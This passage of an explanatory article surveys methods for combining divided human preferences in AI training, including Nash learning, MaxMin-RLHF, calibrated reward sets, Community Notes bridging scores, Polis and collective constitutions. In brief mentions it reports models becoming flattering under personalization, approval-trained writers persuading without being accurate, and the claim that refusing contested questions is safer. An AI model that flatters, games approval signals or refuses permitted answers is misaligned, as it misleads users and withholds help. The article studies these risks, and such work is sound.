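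Mishra also applied a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen, who showed that respecting private choices can conflict with respecting unanimous preferences. In Sen's example, a prude and a libertine have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude prefers that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine read it. The libertine most wants the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each decides only whether he himself reads it, the libertine reads it, although both would prefer that the prude read it.

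Mishra's version, about whether a chatbot should call a political party fascist, doesn't produce this conflict. One teacher ranks the neutral answer first, then "fascist", then "not fascist". The other ranks "not fascist" first, then the neutral answer, then "fascist". If the second teacher decides, as Mishra suggests, the chatbot answers "not fascist", and there is no answer that both teachers prefer to it. Sen's problem can still arise for chatbots, but only if people care what the chatbot tells others, because otherwise it can answer each person differently.

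### One disagreement, several outcomes

Take the earlier example again, in which 60% of teachers rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Suppose we also know how satisfied each group would be, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (60%) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Minority (40%) | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The rules lead to quite different results:

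| Rule | Response | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash learning: never lose a vote to another policy | A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Highest average satisfaction | B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Maximin: help the worst-off group most | B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Calibrated set: reproduce the split | A 60% of the time, B 40% | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Personalization | A for the majority, B for the minority | 1 | 1 | 1 |

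Pooled training also picks B, but only because the options include C, which B beats. Without C, it would pick A, while the average and maximin rules would still pick B.

The maximin row is for a policy that must always give the same response. When everyone gets B, the majority is the worse-off group. Giving A one time in six would bring both groups to 0.83, so a maximin rule that allows mixtures would select that policy, even though it lowers the average.

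### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model. It reads two responses together and predicts the share of people who would prefer the first. Training then looks for the policy

π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a random person prefers a response from π to one from π′. The formula describes a game in which two players each choose a policy to try to win the vote. The solution wins at least half the time on average against any opponent, so both players choosing it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing policy alone.

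If one response beats every other by majority, the solution always produces it. In the example, A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and removing C or adding exact copies of it doesn't change the result. But Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that near-copies can affect the solution, however close they are to the original.

Nash learning differs most from other methods when majorities form a cycle. Munos and colleagues imagine three answers and three types of people. The first type always prefers answer 2 to answer 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. Each type is indifferent about the other pairs. If the types make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, a policy that maximizes a pooled reward always gives answer 1. If the first type becomes slightly more common than the others, the policy switches entirely to answer 2. Nash learning gives answers 1, 2 and 3 in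 shares of 34%, 34% and 32%, and these shares change only gradually as the population changes.

Pairwise predictions also depend less on which responses the developer collected. A response's Bradley–Terry score depends on the alternatives it was compared with, so it can become outdated when a new policy generates different ones. The share of people who prefer one particular response to another stays the same when the other responses change.

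To find the equilibrium, the policy writes one response and an opponent writes another, and the preference model's prediction serves as the reward. In the best-performing version, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the starting model:

π′(y | x) ∝ π(y | x)^(1−m) · π_ref(y | x)^m

When m is 0, the policy plays against itself, and when m is 1, it plays only against the starting model. As in ordinary RLHF, a KL penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model, which also softens majority rule. If the starting model produces A, B and C equally often and τ is 0.1, the equilibrium policy produces A 64% of the time, B 31% and C 5%.

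Munos and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 model as the judge. The judge preferred the best version, with m = 0.125, to ordinary RLHF 59.8% of the time. It preferred the self-play version to RLHF 48.9% of the time, and the version trained only against the starting model 14.8% of the time. Five of the 12 versions did better than RLHF, so the best result partly reflects choosing a version after seeing the results. Munos and colleagues say they meant the experiment to illustrate Nash learning, not to prove that it is better. A test with a single AI judge also can't show how the method treats a divided population.

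### Why it has the best guarantee

Nash learning has the best possible worst-case distortion, even though it gets the lowest average in the example. A learner who sees only anonymous comparisons doesn't know the satisfactions, so it has to choose a response that can't be too bad under any satisfactions that fit the votes.

The proof in *Distortion of AI Alignment* relies on straight-line bounds on the logistic curve. Suppose a teacher gets satisfaction u from the Nash policy's response and v from the response with the highest average, both between 0 and 1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, with satisfaction gaps multiplied by η, the teacher prefers the Nash response with probability σ(η(u − v)). This probability always satisfies

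σ(η(u − v)) − ½ ≤ (η/4) · u − c · v, where c = σ(η) − ½

Averaged over all teachers, the left-hand side can't be negative, because the Nash policy wins at least half of its votes against any response, including the best one. If U is the average satisfaction with the Nash policy and V is the average satisfaction with the best response, then 0 ≤ (η/4) · U − c · V, so V / U is at most η / (4c). When η is 4.6, this gives the 43% guarantee mentioned earlier. No rule can guarantee a smaller V / U from one anonymous comparison per teacher, because populations with different best responses can produce identical votes.

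The Borda winner lacks this protection because it only has to do well against a random alternative and can lose to the best response. The difference grows when a KL penalty or limit keeps the policy near the starting model. Nash learning keeps its guarantee, measured against the best policy that moves no further from that model. In the worst case, the distortion of ordinary RLHF grows exponentially with η, and it is unbounded if the developer samples the two responses in each comparison in a correlated way.

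The guarantee depends on teachers making more mistakes when they care less, because Nash learning can take account of how much people care only if it affects their votes. In the example, everyone votes strictly by their ranking, which corresponds to an infinite η, so there is no guarantee. If the same people chose with η = 4.6, members of the majority would pick A over B only 72% of the time, because they like B nearly as much, while almost everyone in the minority would pick B. B would then win 57% of the votes against A, and Nash learning would choose it too.

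### Raising the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a separate reward model for each group of teachers and then solve

maximize over π: min_u E[r_u(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r_u is the reward model for group u. The policy can't improve its result by pleasing one group at the expense of another that is already worse off.

To find the groups, the method starts with a chosen number of reward models and assigns each teacher to the one that best predicts their answers. It then retrains each reward model on the answers of its assigned teachers, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Then, during policy training, each step finds the group with the lowest average reward and improves the policy for that group.

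The main experiment used teachers simulated by GPT-4, with two groups whose tastes differed. As the ratio between the groups went from 1:1 to 10:1, a single reward model's accuracy on the smaller group's choices fell from 70% to 42%, while its accuracy on the larger group's rose from 67% to 72%. Chakraborty and colleagues then trained policies on three pairs of groups and had GPT-4 compare them with the starting model, a 7-billion-parameter model called Tulu 2. The table gives the win rates for the two groups in each pair:

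| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward model, 1:1 data | One reward model, 10:1 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| Second | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| Third | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF did better for both groups in every pair. But its training data seems to have contained equal numbers from each group, so the fairest comparison is with the 1:1 column. There, the second group's advantage is between 2 and 8 points, which is not much for a test with only 50 prompts. The groups were also unusually easy to find, and the method sorted every simulated teacher correctly by its fourth round. Real people rarely fall into two neat types, and they can't be sorted this way if the dataset doesn't record who gave each answer.

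Comparing the groups' satisfaction is harder still. Comparisons reveal only differences between scores, so adding 1 to all of the minority's scores in the example would change none of its choices. But the minority would then score 1, 2 and 1.9, at least as much as the majority under every response, and the maximin rule would switch from B to A. The comparisons can't determine when two groups are equally satisfied, so the developer has to decide. Even with a good scale, a small group that dislikes everything could control the policy.

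Maximizing average satisfaction needs less information, because adding a constant to a group's scores doesn't change which option is best. The result still depends on how large one group's score gaps are relative to another's. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that when satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features, maximizing the average is a linear optimization problem. Their formulation also makes other social goals easy to add.

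### A set of reward models that reproduces the split

Another approach is to preserve the disagreement. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward models and give each a share α_j of the vote. The set's prediction for a pair is the combined share of the reward models that prefer A:

p̂(A ≻ B) = Σ_j α_j · 1[r_j(A) > r_j(B)]

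A set of reward models is calibrated if the weighted share of models that prefer response A to response B, p̂, matches the share of teachers who do, p. Its error is the average of (p̂ − p)² over pairs of responses. In the running example, a reward model with a 60% share that ranks A, B, C and another with a 40% share that ranks B, C, A would match every vote exactly. A developer could train a policy on each model, then show users both answers, combine the answers, let users choose, or pick a policy at random according to the shares.

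This doesn't require knowing who gave each answer, and the set can be small. If you drew k teachers at random and used their true rankings, the expected squared error would be at most 1 / (4k), so 25 reward models would be enough for a typical error of 10 percentage points. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is much harder. Halpern and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can always find one unless P = NP, even for a single prompt with every vote share known.

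In practice, they train one reward model on the vote shares, train the next on the errors that remain, and then readjust the shares. They tested this on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Sets of two to four reward models had lower error on new prompts than the best possible single one, and the gains levelled off at about six. Reward models in the same set ranked 100 responses to a prompt in clearly different orders.

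The single reward model is a weaker baseline than it sounds, because it counts as one vote on each pair and so always predicts 0% or 100%. On a 60–40 split, its squared error is at least 0.16. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which the comparison left out, can predict 60% from the gap between its scores. The experiment shows that a few consistent points of view can represent a divided population better than the majority's view alone, but not that they predict votes better than a single set of scores would. It also didn't include training a policy on each.

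A calibrated set also may not recover the real groups. If half of the teachers rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Fitting a set to pairs therefore can't distinguish the two populations, even though B is nobody's favourite in the first and the favourite of half the teachers in the second.

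Some reward models in a set could also be extreme. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove the outliers without losing much calibration, but this helps little when people are deeply divided. In MultiPref, an average of 63% of teachers choose the more popular response, so even a reward model that always sides with the majority conflicts with 37% of the answers. A reward model counts as an outlier only if it conflicts with more than twice that share, or 74%. One that always sided with the minority would conflict with 63%, so even that model wouldn't count as an outlier. Halpern and colleagues add that on highly contested or sensitive questions, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reproducing the population's split.

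### A reward model for each user

Personalization goes further and treats each user as having their own reward. Nobody gives a chatbot enough feedback to train a full reward model, so most methods share the work between users. One common form, which the survey by Halpern and colleagues describes, combines a few shared reward models:

r_i(x, y) = w_i1 · r_1(x, y) + … + w_ik · r_k(x, y)

Many people's answers determine the shared reward models r_1 to r_k, and a few comparisons from user i determine the weights. Other methods summarize each user as a short list of numbers or add a small set of adjustable parameters to a shared model.

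In the running example, personalization gives everyone their favourite response, but only if the system can identify each user's group. A majority member who gets B loses 0.2, while a minority member who gets A loses 1, so the system should give B unless the probability that the user belongs to the majority is at least 83%. When it has little data about a user, a good personalized system would often choose the same response as the average-satisfaction rule.

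Personalization also can't settle questions where one person's answer affects others, or where an institution needs one system for everybody. Conitzer and colleagues compare choosing between one AI system and several to a group deciding where to have dinner. Splitting up lets everyone eat what they like, but it may divide people unnecessarily, and unlike restaurants, AI systems with different goals may come into conflict. Personalization can also lead to flattery and echo chambers. User profiles made models too agreeable in a test by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, and Halpern and colleagues prefer a small set of reward models to one for each person partly to avoid echo chambers.

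### Asking richer questions

Pooled votes don't show how strongly people feel, but asking each person a second question can help. If 50% of people choose A over B, everyone might be indifferent, or half might strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B. If each person answered two similar questions independently, indifferent people would give matching answers half the time, and people with strong preferences would nearly always do so.

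This matters for rules that depend on how satisfaction is distributed. Suppose one response gives everybody a satisfaction of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies everyone's satisfaction ranks the first response higher, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. The two-comparison results in the survey by Halpern and colleagues apply to models where satisfaction depends on known features. A developer who knows the mix of preferences can optimize any measure of welfare they choose. In a related model, asking people to choose the best of three responses reveals nearly everything about the mix.

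Getting more answers from each person helps only if the rule takes into account which answers came from the same person. *Distortion of AI Alignment* shows that the lower bounds on the distortion of Borda and Nash learning stay the same however many comparisons each person makes, because both methods add up the votes for each pair and ignore who cast them.

Response times are easier to collect, since the interface can record them without extra questions. But a slow answer could just as easily come from a long text or an interruption as from a weak preference. A developer would at least have to correct for the length of the responses. Also, if a contractor let a chatbot choose and waited a few minutes before clicking, the delay would look like careful thought.

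### Who should choose the rule

At present, developers choose the rule, often without saying so. Mishra wants them to publish it in the model card, the document that describes a model's training and limits. If all developers used the same rule, their models would be easier to compare, but Mishra admits that it isn't obvious how they would agree on one.

Conitzer and colleagues want the rule for combining preferences to be an explicit step in training. Several people would rank the responses to a prompt, a chosen voting rule would combine their rankings, and the reward model would learn from the result. Alternatively, a model could learn to predict each person's ratings from their characteristics, simulate a representative population and combine the predicted ratings. The people giving feedback could be a representative sample, like a citizens' assembly, or elected representatives. Conitzer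 and colleagues leave open whether everyone should count equally, since some teachers know more than others.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, think this covers too little of the process. They argue that the public should also have a say in whether to build a system, which data to use and what to optimize. They want the decision about how much weight each affected group gets at each stage to be democratic too, for instance through a council that deliberates with expert advice, so that developers can't override the public with technical arguments.

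The council would need its own voting rule, and someone would have to choose that rule too. Constitutions have the same problem, and countries manage with procedures that most people accept even when they lose. A harder practical problem is that few members of the public could say whether they prefer Borda or maximin, but they could judge cases like the one above and say whether a 60% majority should get its favourite answer if the other 40% get nothing from it. Bachmann and colleagues don't test any such procedure, so it is unclear whether people would give stable answers. Publishing the current rule would be much easier and would let outsiders criticize it.

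### Whether preferences are the right thing to combine

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more fundamentally that preferences are the wrong thing to combine. They argue that a preference leaves out the reasons and values behind it, and that some values can't be traded against each other on a single scale. They think an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. Bachmann and colleagues describe similar work that emphasizes deliberation and changes in collective values.

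The objection is convincing for roles that already have standards. We don't expect a doctor to poll patients on whether to mention a side effect. In the college-admissions chatbot example, most students would vote against hearing about the Pell Grant, but a good adviser would mention it anyway, because helping students pay for college is part of the job. We can reach that answer without a voting rule that measures how much the poorer students care.

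It is less helpful where the role leaves the matter open, as with the tone of a poem or the length of an explanation. People also disagree about the standards themselves, and about which should win when honesty and kindness conflict. Negotiation may change people's minds, which counting votes can't do, but if they still disagree afterward, they need a rule for deciding. Conitzer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by treating the principles as voters. A separate model would score each response by each principle, and a voting rule would combine the scores. Arrow's theorem would apply to the principles' rankings just as it does to people's.

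## Rewarding agreement between people who usually disagree

People can find common ground by negotiating, or by combining their votes with a rule that accounts for who usually agrees with whom. Under such a rule, ten approvals from people who disagree about most things count for more than ten from one side.

The argument for such a rule is that people who usually agree tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose half of all fact-checking comments are accurate, and readers belong to two camps whose members all judge alike. Each camp approves 80% of accurate comments and 20% of inaccurate ones. Approval from one camp makes the odds 4 to 1 that a comment is accurate, whether ten of its members vote or ten thousand. Approval from both camps makes the odds 16 to 1, if they make their mistakes independently. Opposite biases raise the odds further, because a false comment that favors one camp tends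 to annoy the other. If only 2% of inaccurate comments won approval from both camps, instead of the 4% expected from independent mistakes, the odds would be 32 to 1.

In the same example, the rule also withholds more than a third of accurate comments, because only 64% win over both camps. It is most likely to withhold truths that one camp would rather not hear. If both camps believe the same myths, the second camp's approval adds no information and the odds stay at 4 to 1. On questions of taste or values, cross-group agreement shows only that different kinds of people find an answer acceptable. The Borda count also favors compromise, but it ignores who supports which answer.

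### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes, which began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, lets volunteers on the social network X write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note Helpful (1), Somewhat Helpful (0.5) or Not Helpful (0). X tells its users that a note appears once enough contributors from different points of view have rated it helpful.

The algorithm behind this, which *Birdwatch* (2022) introduced, models each rating as a sum of four parts:

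r̂_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here r̂_un is the predicted rating of note n by rater u, μ is the general level of all ratings, i_u is the rater's leniency, and i_n is the note's helpfulness. The numbers f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints with 0 in the middle. Their product raises the prediction when the two are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The algorithm infers the sides from who rates alike, so nobody labels them. Li and Bakker (2026) note in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that in practice negative values match left-leaning raters and positive values match right-leaning ones.

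The algorithm chooses the numbers that minimize the squared errors plus a penalty. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, gives the current version:

Σ (r_un − r̂_un)² + 0.15 · (μ² + i_u² + i_n²) + 0.03 · (f_u² + f_n²)

The first term compares each actual rating r_un with its prediction. The other terms keep the numbers close to zero unless the ratings justify larger ones. The note's score is i_n alone. X shows a note if i_n is at least 0.40 and the note passes some further checks, one of which is that f_n lies between −0.5 and 0.5. X labels a note Not Helpful if its score is −0.08 or lower, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), and notes with scores in between need more ratings.

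Suppose 100 people rate each of two notes. Eighty of them are on the left (f_u = −1) and 20 on the right (f_u = 1), and the general level plus leniency is 0.2 for everybody. With those numbers held fixed, the algorithm gives:

| Note | Average rating, left | Average rating, right | Average rating, all | Helpfulness i_n | Viewpoint f_n | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 | 0.27 | −0.51 | No |
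| Bridging | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.44 | −0.04 | Yes |

The partisan note loses despite its higher average rating. Without penalties, the equations 0.2 + i_n − f_n = 1 for the left and 0.2 + i_n + f_n = 0 for the right would give it a helpfulness of 0.3 and a viewpoint of −0.5. The penalties change both slightly. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that a large viewpoint number best accounts for ratings that differ by side, which leaves little for helpfulness to explain.

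The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint, which matters most when only one side has voted. If the 80 people on the left all rate the partisan note Helpful and nobody on the right rates it, it is impossible to tell from the ratings whether the note is good or merely suits the left. The algorithm attributes the ratings mostly to viewpoint, because that incurs a smaller penalty, and gives the note a helpfulness of only 0.13.

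### Good notes that wait too long

The penalty also makes the score depend on how many people have voted. Laprevotte calculates that every note in effect starts with about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. If r̄ is the average rating after subtracting the other three parts, and k is the number of ratings, then:

i_n = r̄ · k / (k + 8.97)

The bridging note has an r̄ of 0.5, so it needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40 if the raters are evenly split between the sides. With the 80–20 split in the table, it needs about 56.

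One odd side effect is that a Helpful rating from a very lenient rater can push a note that was just over the threshold back under it. If the rater's predicted rating, before accounting for the note's helpfulness, is 0.7, then rating the note Helpful adds only 0.3 to its evidence, which is below the required average of 0.40. Laprevotte also cites *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) for the point that nobody has formally characterized what this kind of ranking guarantees. For Borda and Nash learning, there are theorems about what they can get wrong.

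X publishes about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post. Lack of attention, and not just political division, is a large part of the reason the other 91% go unpublished. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that were waiting for more ratings and passed every check except the one on helpfulness. Of these, 33.7% had good enough ratings but too few of them. Among those at least 180 days old, 44% received no further ratings after the first day from raters whose votes count.

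Laprevotte proposes publishing a note if its evidence is at least as strong as that behind five notes X has already published. One note's evidence is as strong as another's if it has at least as much support and no more opposition from each side, and at least as many raters, including raters far from the centre. The note must also have a minimum level of support and still qualify after one extra hostile rating, and no rejected note may have stronger evidence.

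On 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, this rule published 75.4% of the notes that X published, plus 35,945 that X didn't. When both published a note, the rule did so a median of 0.9 hours earlier. X sometimes shows notes to randomly chosen raters. Their verdicts were "helpful" 85.8% of the time for the added notes, 86.5% for notes that only X published, and 90.8% for all notes that X published. These verdicts also measure approval, so they can't show whether the added notes are as accurate as X's.

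Since late 2025, X has also loosened its own system by using a second model, the Gaussian scorer, to publish some notes with fewer ratings. Meta adopted a similar system in 2025 and published only 6% of proposed notes. Laprevotte cites a March 2026 assessment by Meta's Oversight Board that raised doubts about speed and manipulation.

### Are the published notes accurate?

The best direct evidence on accuracy comes from notes about COVID-19 vaccines. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe an evaluation that found 97% of these notes entirely accurate. This is impressive for volunteers writing on a divisive subject, but they could cite a large medical literature, so the evaluation is weak evidence about the accuracy of notes on, say, the motives behind a policy.

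Notes also seem to change what people share. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62%. The total effect is smaller, because notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement has already happened.

Researchers can't find the accurate notes that the algorithm withheld by checking only the published ones. A well-sourced note that embarrasses one party may get the same ratings as the partisan note in the table, and the formula would treat the two identically. To estimate how many accurate notes are lost this way, researchers would have to fact-check a sample of rejected notes with large viewpoint numbers. Expert checks would also help with the opposite problem, false notes that both sides believe.

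The algorithm also bridges only one disagreement at a time. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X represents viewpoints with a single number to avoid overfitting and expects to add dimensions as its data grow. The deployed system adds separate models for particular topics and groups, but each also uses one number. A note could therefore appeal to both left and right but divide religious from secular readers, or urban from rural ones, and still count as bridging. People who never rate notes don't appear on the scale.

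### Training a model to write bridging notes

A score for broad approval could also serve as a reward. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, call this reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). Their proposal works like this:

1. A language model writes a note about a post.
2. A reward model predicts how various types of rater would rate the note.
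3. The Community Notes formula turns these predictions into an expected helpfulness score.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring notes more likely.

The partisan note has a higher average rating than the bridging one, so ordinary pooled training would reward it more. RLCF would reverse that order. Predicting separate ratings in step 2 also means a developer could see which people a draft is likely to put off, which a single predicted score would not show.

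Li and colleagues didn't train a model this way, and they warn that a simple version would converge on a safe, bland style. They suggest also rewarding new styles and kinds of research, but don't settle how to balance this against approval. Blandness matters less in a two-sentence correction than in essays or advice.

Their other, more serious worry is that a model trained for approval could learn to write notes that persuade both sides without being accurate. Flattering one camp isn't enough to win agreement from both, but raters on both sides may be equally unable to check a source. Wen and colleagues found that training against hurried judges can raise approval with little change in correctness. Li and colleagues suggest having AI models debate a note's merits to help raters, and would leave the decision to publish to people.

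*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the name RLCF for another method, training on citation signals, which reflect what a research community rewards. A paper can collect many citations from one school of thought, so a high citation count does not require agreement between opposed groups.

### AI writers on the live system

X has let outside developers run AI note writers since September 2025, but only people rate the notes. Li and Bakker ran one of these writers from November 2025 to January 2026. It searched the web, decided whether the evidence justified a note, wrote one and filtered the result. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings.

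X published 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. But X offered a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, so the AI notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored higher than the human ones, 0.21 compared with 0.18.

They conclude that AI notes do better than human notes with raters across the political spectrum, but the advantage is uneven. When they divided raters into three groups, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher among neutral and left-leaning raters and only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones. Their main model predicts that AI notes do worse than human notes among raters beyond about 0.55 on the right of the scale. A higher average can therefore come mostly from people in the middle and on one side, and a bridging score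 should discount that kind of gain. The test also involved no training on ratings, so it is evidence about AI writing rather than RLCF.

A closer test is the Community Writer, which the Community Notes team runs. One of its two writing models is CN Grok, a version of the Grok language model with extra training on Community Notes data about what people had found helpful. That resembles RLCF, though Miller and colleagues do not identify the predicted helpfulness score as the reward. In June 2026, the Community Writer produced:

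| Share of all Community Notes activity | Community Writer |
|---|---|
| Proposed notes | 41% |
| Notes rated Helpful | 52% |
| Views of Helpful notes | 55% |
| Ratings used | 22% |

According to these figures, its notes were about 1.6 times as likely as other notes to be rated Helpful. The extra training may explain some of this difference, but so may the rest of the system. One model picks posts that are likely to receive a successful note, several others reject weak drafts, and another deletes notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of writing techniques is limited. An experiment could give CN Grok and a Grok without the extra training the same posts and filters, then have experts check the notes for accuracy.

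AI writers have increased the supply of Helpful notes. The daily number, counting human and AI notes together, rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. In June 2026, 42% of posts with a Helpful note had only AI notes. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw no need to propose an alternative, which may be right, but some people may also have stopped looking for one. When one system writes half of the successful notes, a mistake it repeats can reach many posts, and the raters are the only people likely to stop it.

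### Polis and a constitution written by the public

Community Notes rates comments about facts. Polis, an online discussion tool, applies a similar idea to opinions, and Taiwan's vTaiwan project used it in 2015 to find common ground on regulating Uber. Participants write short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's. They can't reply to one another. Polis groups people who vote alike, then calculates a group-aware consensus for each statement:

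consensus(s) = Π_g (A_g + 1) / (N_g + 2)

A_g is the number of people in group g who agree with statement s, and N_g is the number in that group who voted on it. The product runs over all groups. The added 1 and 2 keep a group with very few votes from producing a share of exactly 0% or 100%.

Suppose everyone in a group of 80 agrees with a statement and everyone in a group of 20 disagrees. The statement scores 81/82 × 1/22, or about 0.04. A statement with 70% agreement in both groups scores about 0.47. Each group counts equally, so a group of 20 can block a statement as effectively as a group of 80. This protects minorities, but it makes the result depend on how the software divides people into groups. If it merged the two groups, the first statement would win, with 80% agreement against 70% for the second.

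In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research organization, used Polis to draft principles for a language model. About 1,000 Americans contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organizers chose participants to reflect the US population in age, gender, income and geography, but screened them for some familiarity with AI. Polis sorted them into two opinion groups, which agreed on most statements.

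The researchers removed unsuitable and duplicate statements, kept those with a high group-aware consensus, and reworded them as instructions for choosing between responses. For instance, a statement that AI should be fair would become an instruction to choose the fairer response. About half of the resulting public document overlapped with Anthropic's list of principles, but it put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. The researchers then trained one model on each document, using AI feedback based on its principles.

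*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports that the two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and that people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model refused. These differences are encouraging, but the public's values may not explain all of them, because the two documents also differed in wording, length and structure.

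The method left out some of the most important disagreements. Statements that AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights did not get enough support across the groups, and neither did statements that it should put personal liberty first. The model still has to answer questions where the two conflict, and its answers then depend on the remaining principles, whoever interprets them, and its earlier training.

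### OpenAI's public input

OpenAI tried a different approach for its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants didn't read the Spec. They each saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjective questions, ranked four responses to each prompt, and explained their choices. A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same responses according to the Spec.

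People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models turned them into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

The 80% figure is weaker support for the Spec than it appears. The ranking model had already trained on human preferences, so it may have agreed with people for reasons unrelated to the Spec. The average also doesn't show whether the disagreements were spread evenly or came mostly from one group. OpenAI focused on preferences shared across the crowd and left deeper disagreement for later work. It also acknowledges that all participants had to read English and that it didn't check the final proposals with them.

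Such a filter can hide conflicts between criteria, as a dataset from the same study shows. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 prompts. Participants wrote some of the criteria and rated the others from −10 to 10. The full version of the dataset keeps criteria that conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the model should avoid moral or religious commentary under one criterion and provide Islamic context under another.

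A shorter version keeps up to four criteria per prompt, chosen for high average ratings and compatibility with one another. In a follow-up with 982 people, 297 of them new, both versions correctly predicted which of two responses a person preferred in a little over 60% of cases. They matched the crowd's combined ranking on about three quarters of pairs. Removing the conflicting criteria reduced accuracy very little, but a test of average preferences would hardly detect the loss of a minority's criteria.

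Hitzig and colleagues say that the short list often reflects the dominant views among their participants. In one prompt, a parent wants help explaining to a child the family's beliefs about being gay. Under the short list, the model should avoid personal opinions and also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many religious parents would reject the second criterion, so a rule based on cross-group agreement might have dropped it. Some readers would welcome that as neutrality, others would see it as letting prejudice override a moral truth, and the votes can't show who is right.

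OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that it was still investing in collective alignment. In October, it reorganized its Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. People easily agree on broad values like these, but the difficult cases arise when two of them conflict, so judgements of particular answers remain useful.

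### Writing a statement that a group can accept

The Habermas Machine writes new statements, whereas Polis can only choose among statements that people have already written. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented it in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group gives an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several group statements, and a reward model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The members then criticize the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to revise it.

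The experiments involved more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants with a financial incentive to do well, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat professional mediators. Agreement within groups also rose by about 8 percentage points. On an evenly split question, that is roughly four people in a hundred changing sides.

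The Schulze method can select a statement that three members of a group prefer and two oppose, so it doesn't require cross-group agreement. The minority can still influence the result by criticizing the statement before it is revised. Tessler and colleagues found that the revised statements gave dissenting views more weight than the size of the minority alone would suggest. Revision has an advantage over choosing from a fixed list of responses, because a new sentence may satisfy an objection that no existing option addresses.

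The machine could also satisfy people by writing vague statements. Two groups might both endorse "a fair tax system" while wanting opposite taxes. External judges rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative than the human ones, which is some evidence against this, but a clear statement can still avoid the hardest part of a dispute. One could test for this by asking each member what policy the statement implies and comparing their answers.

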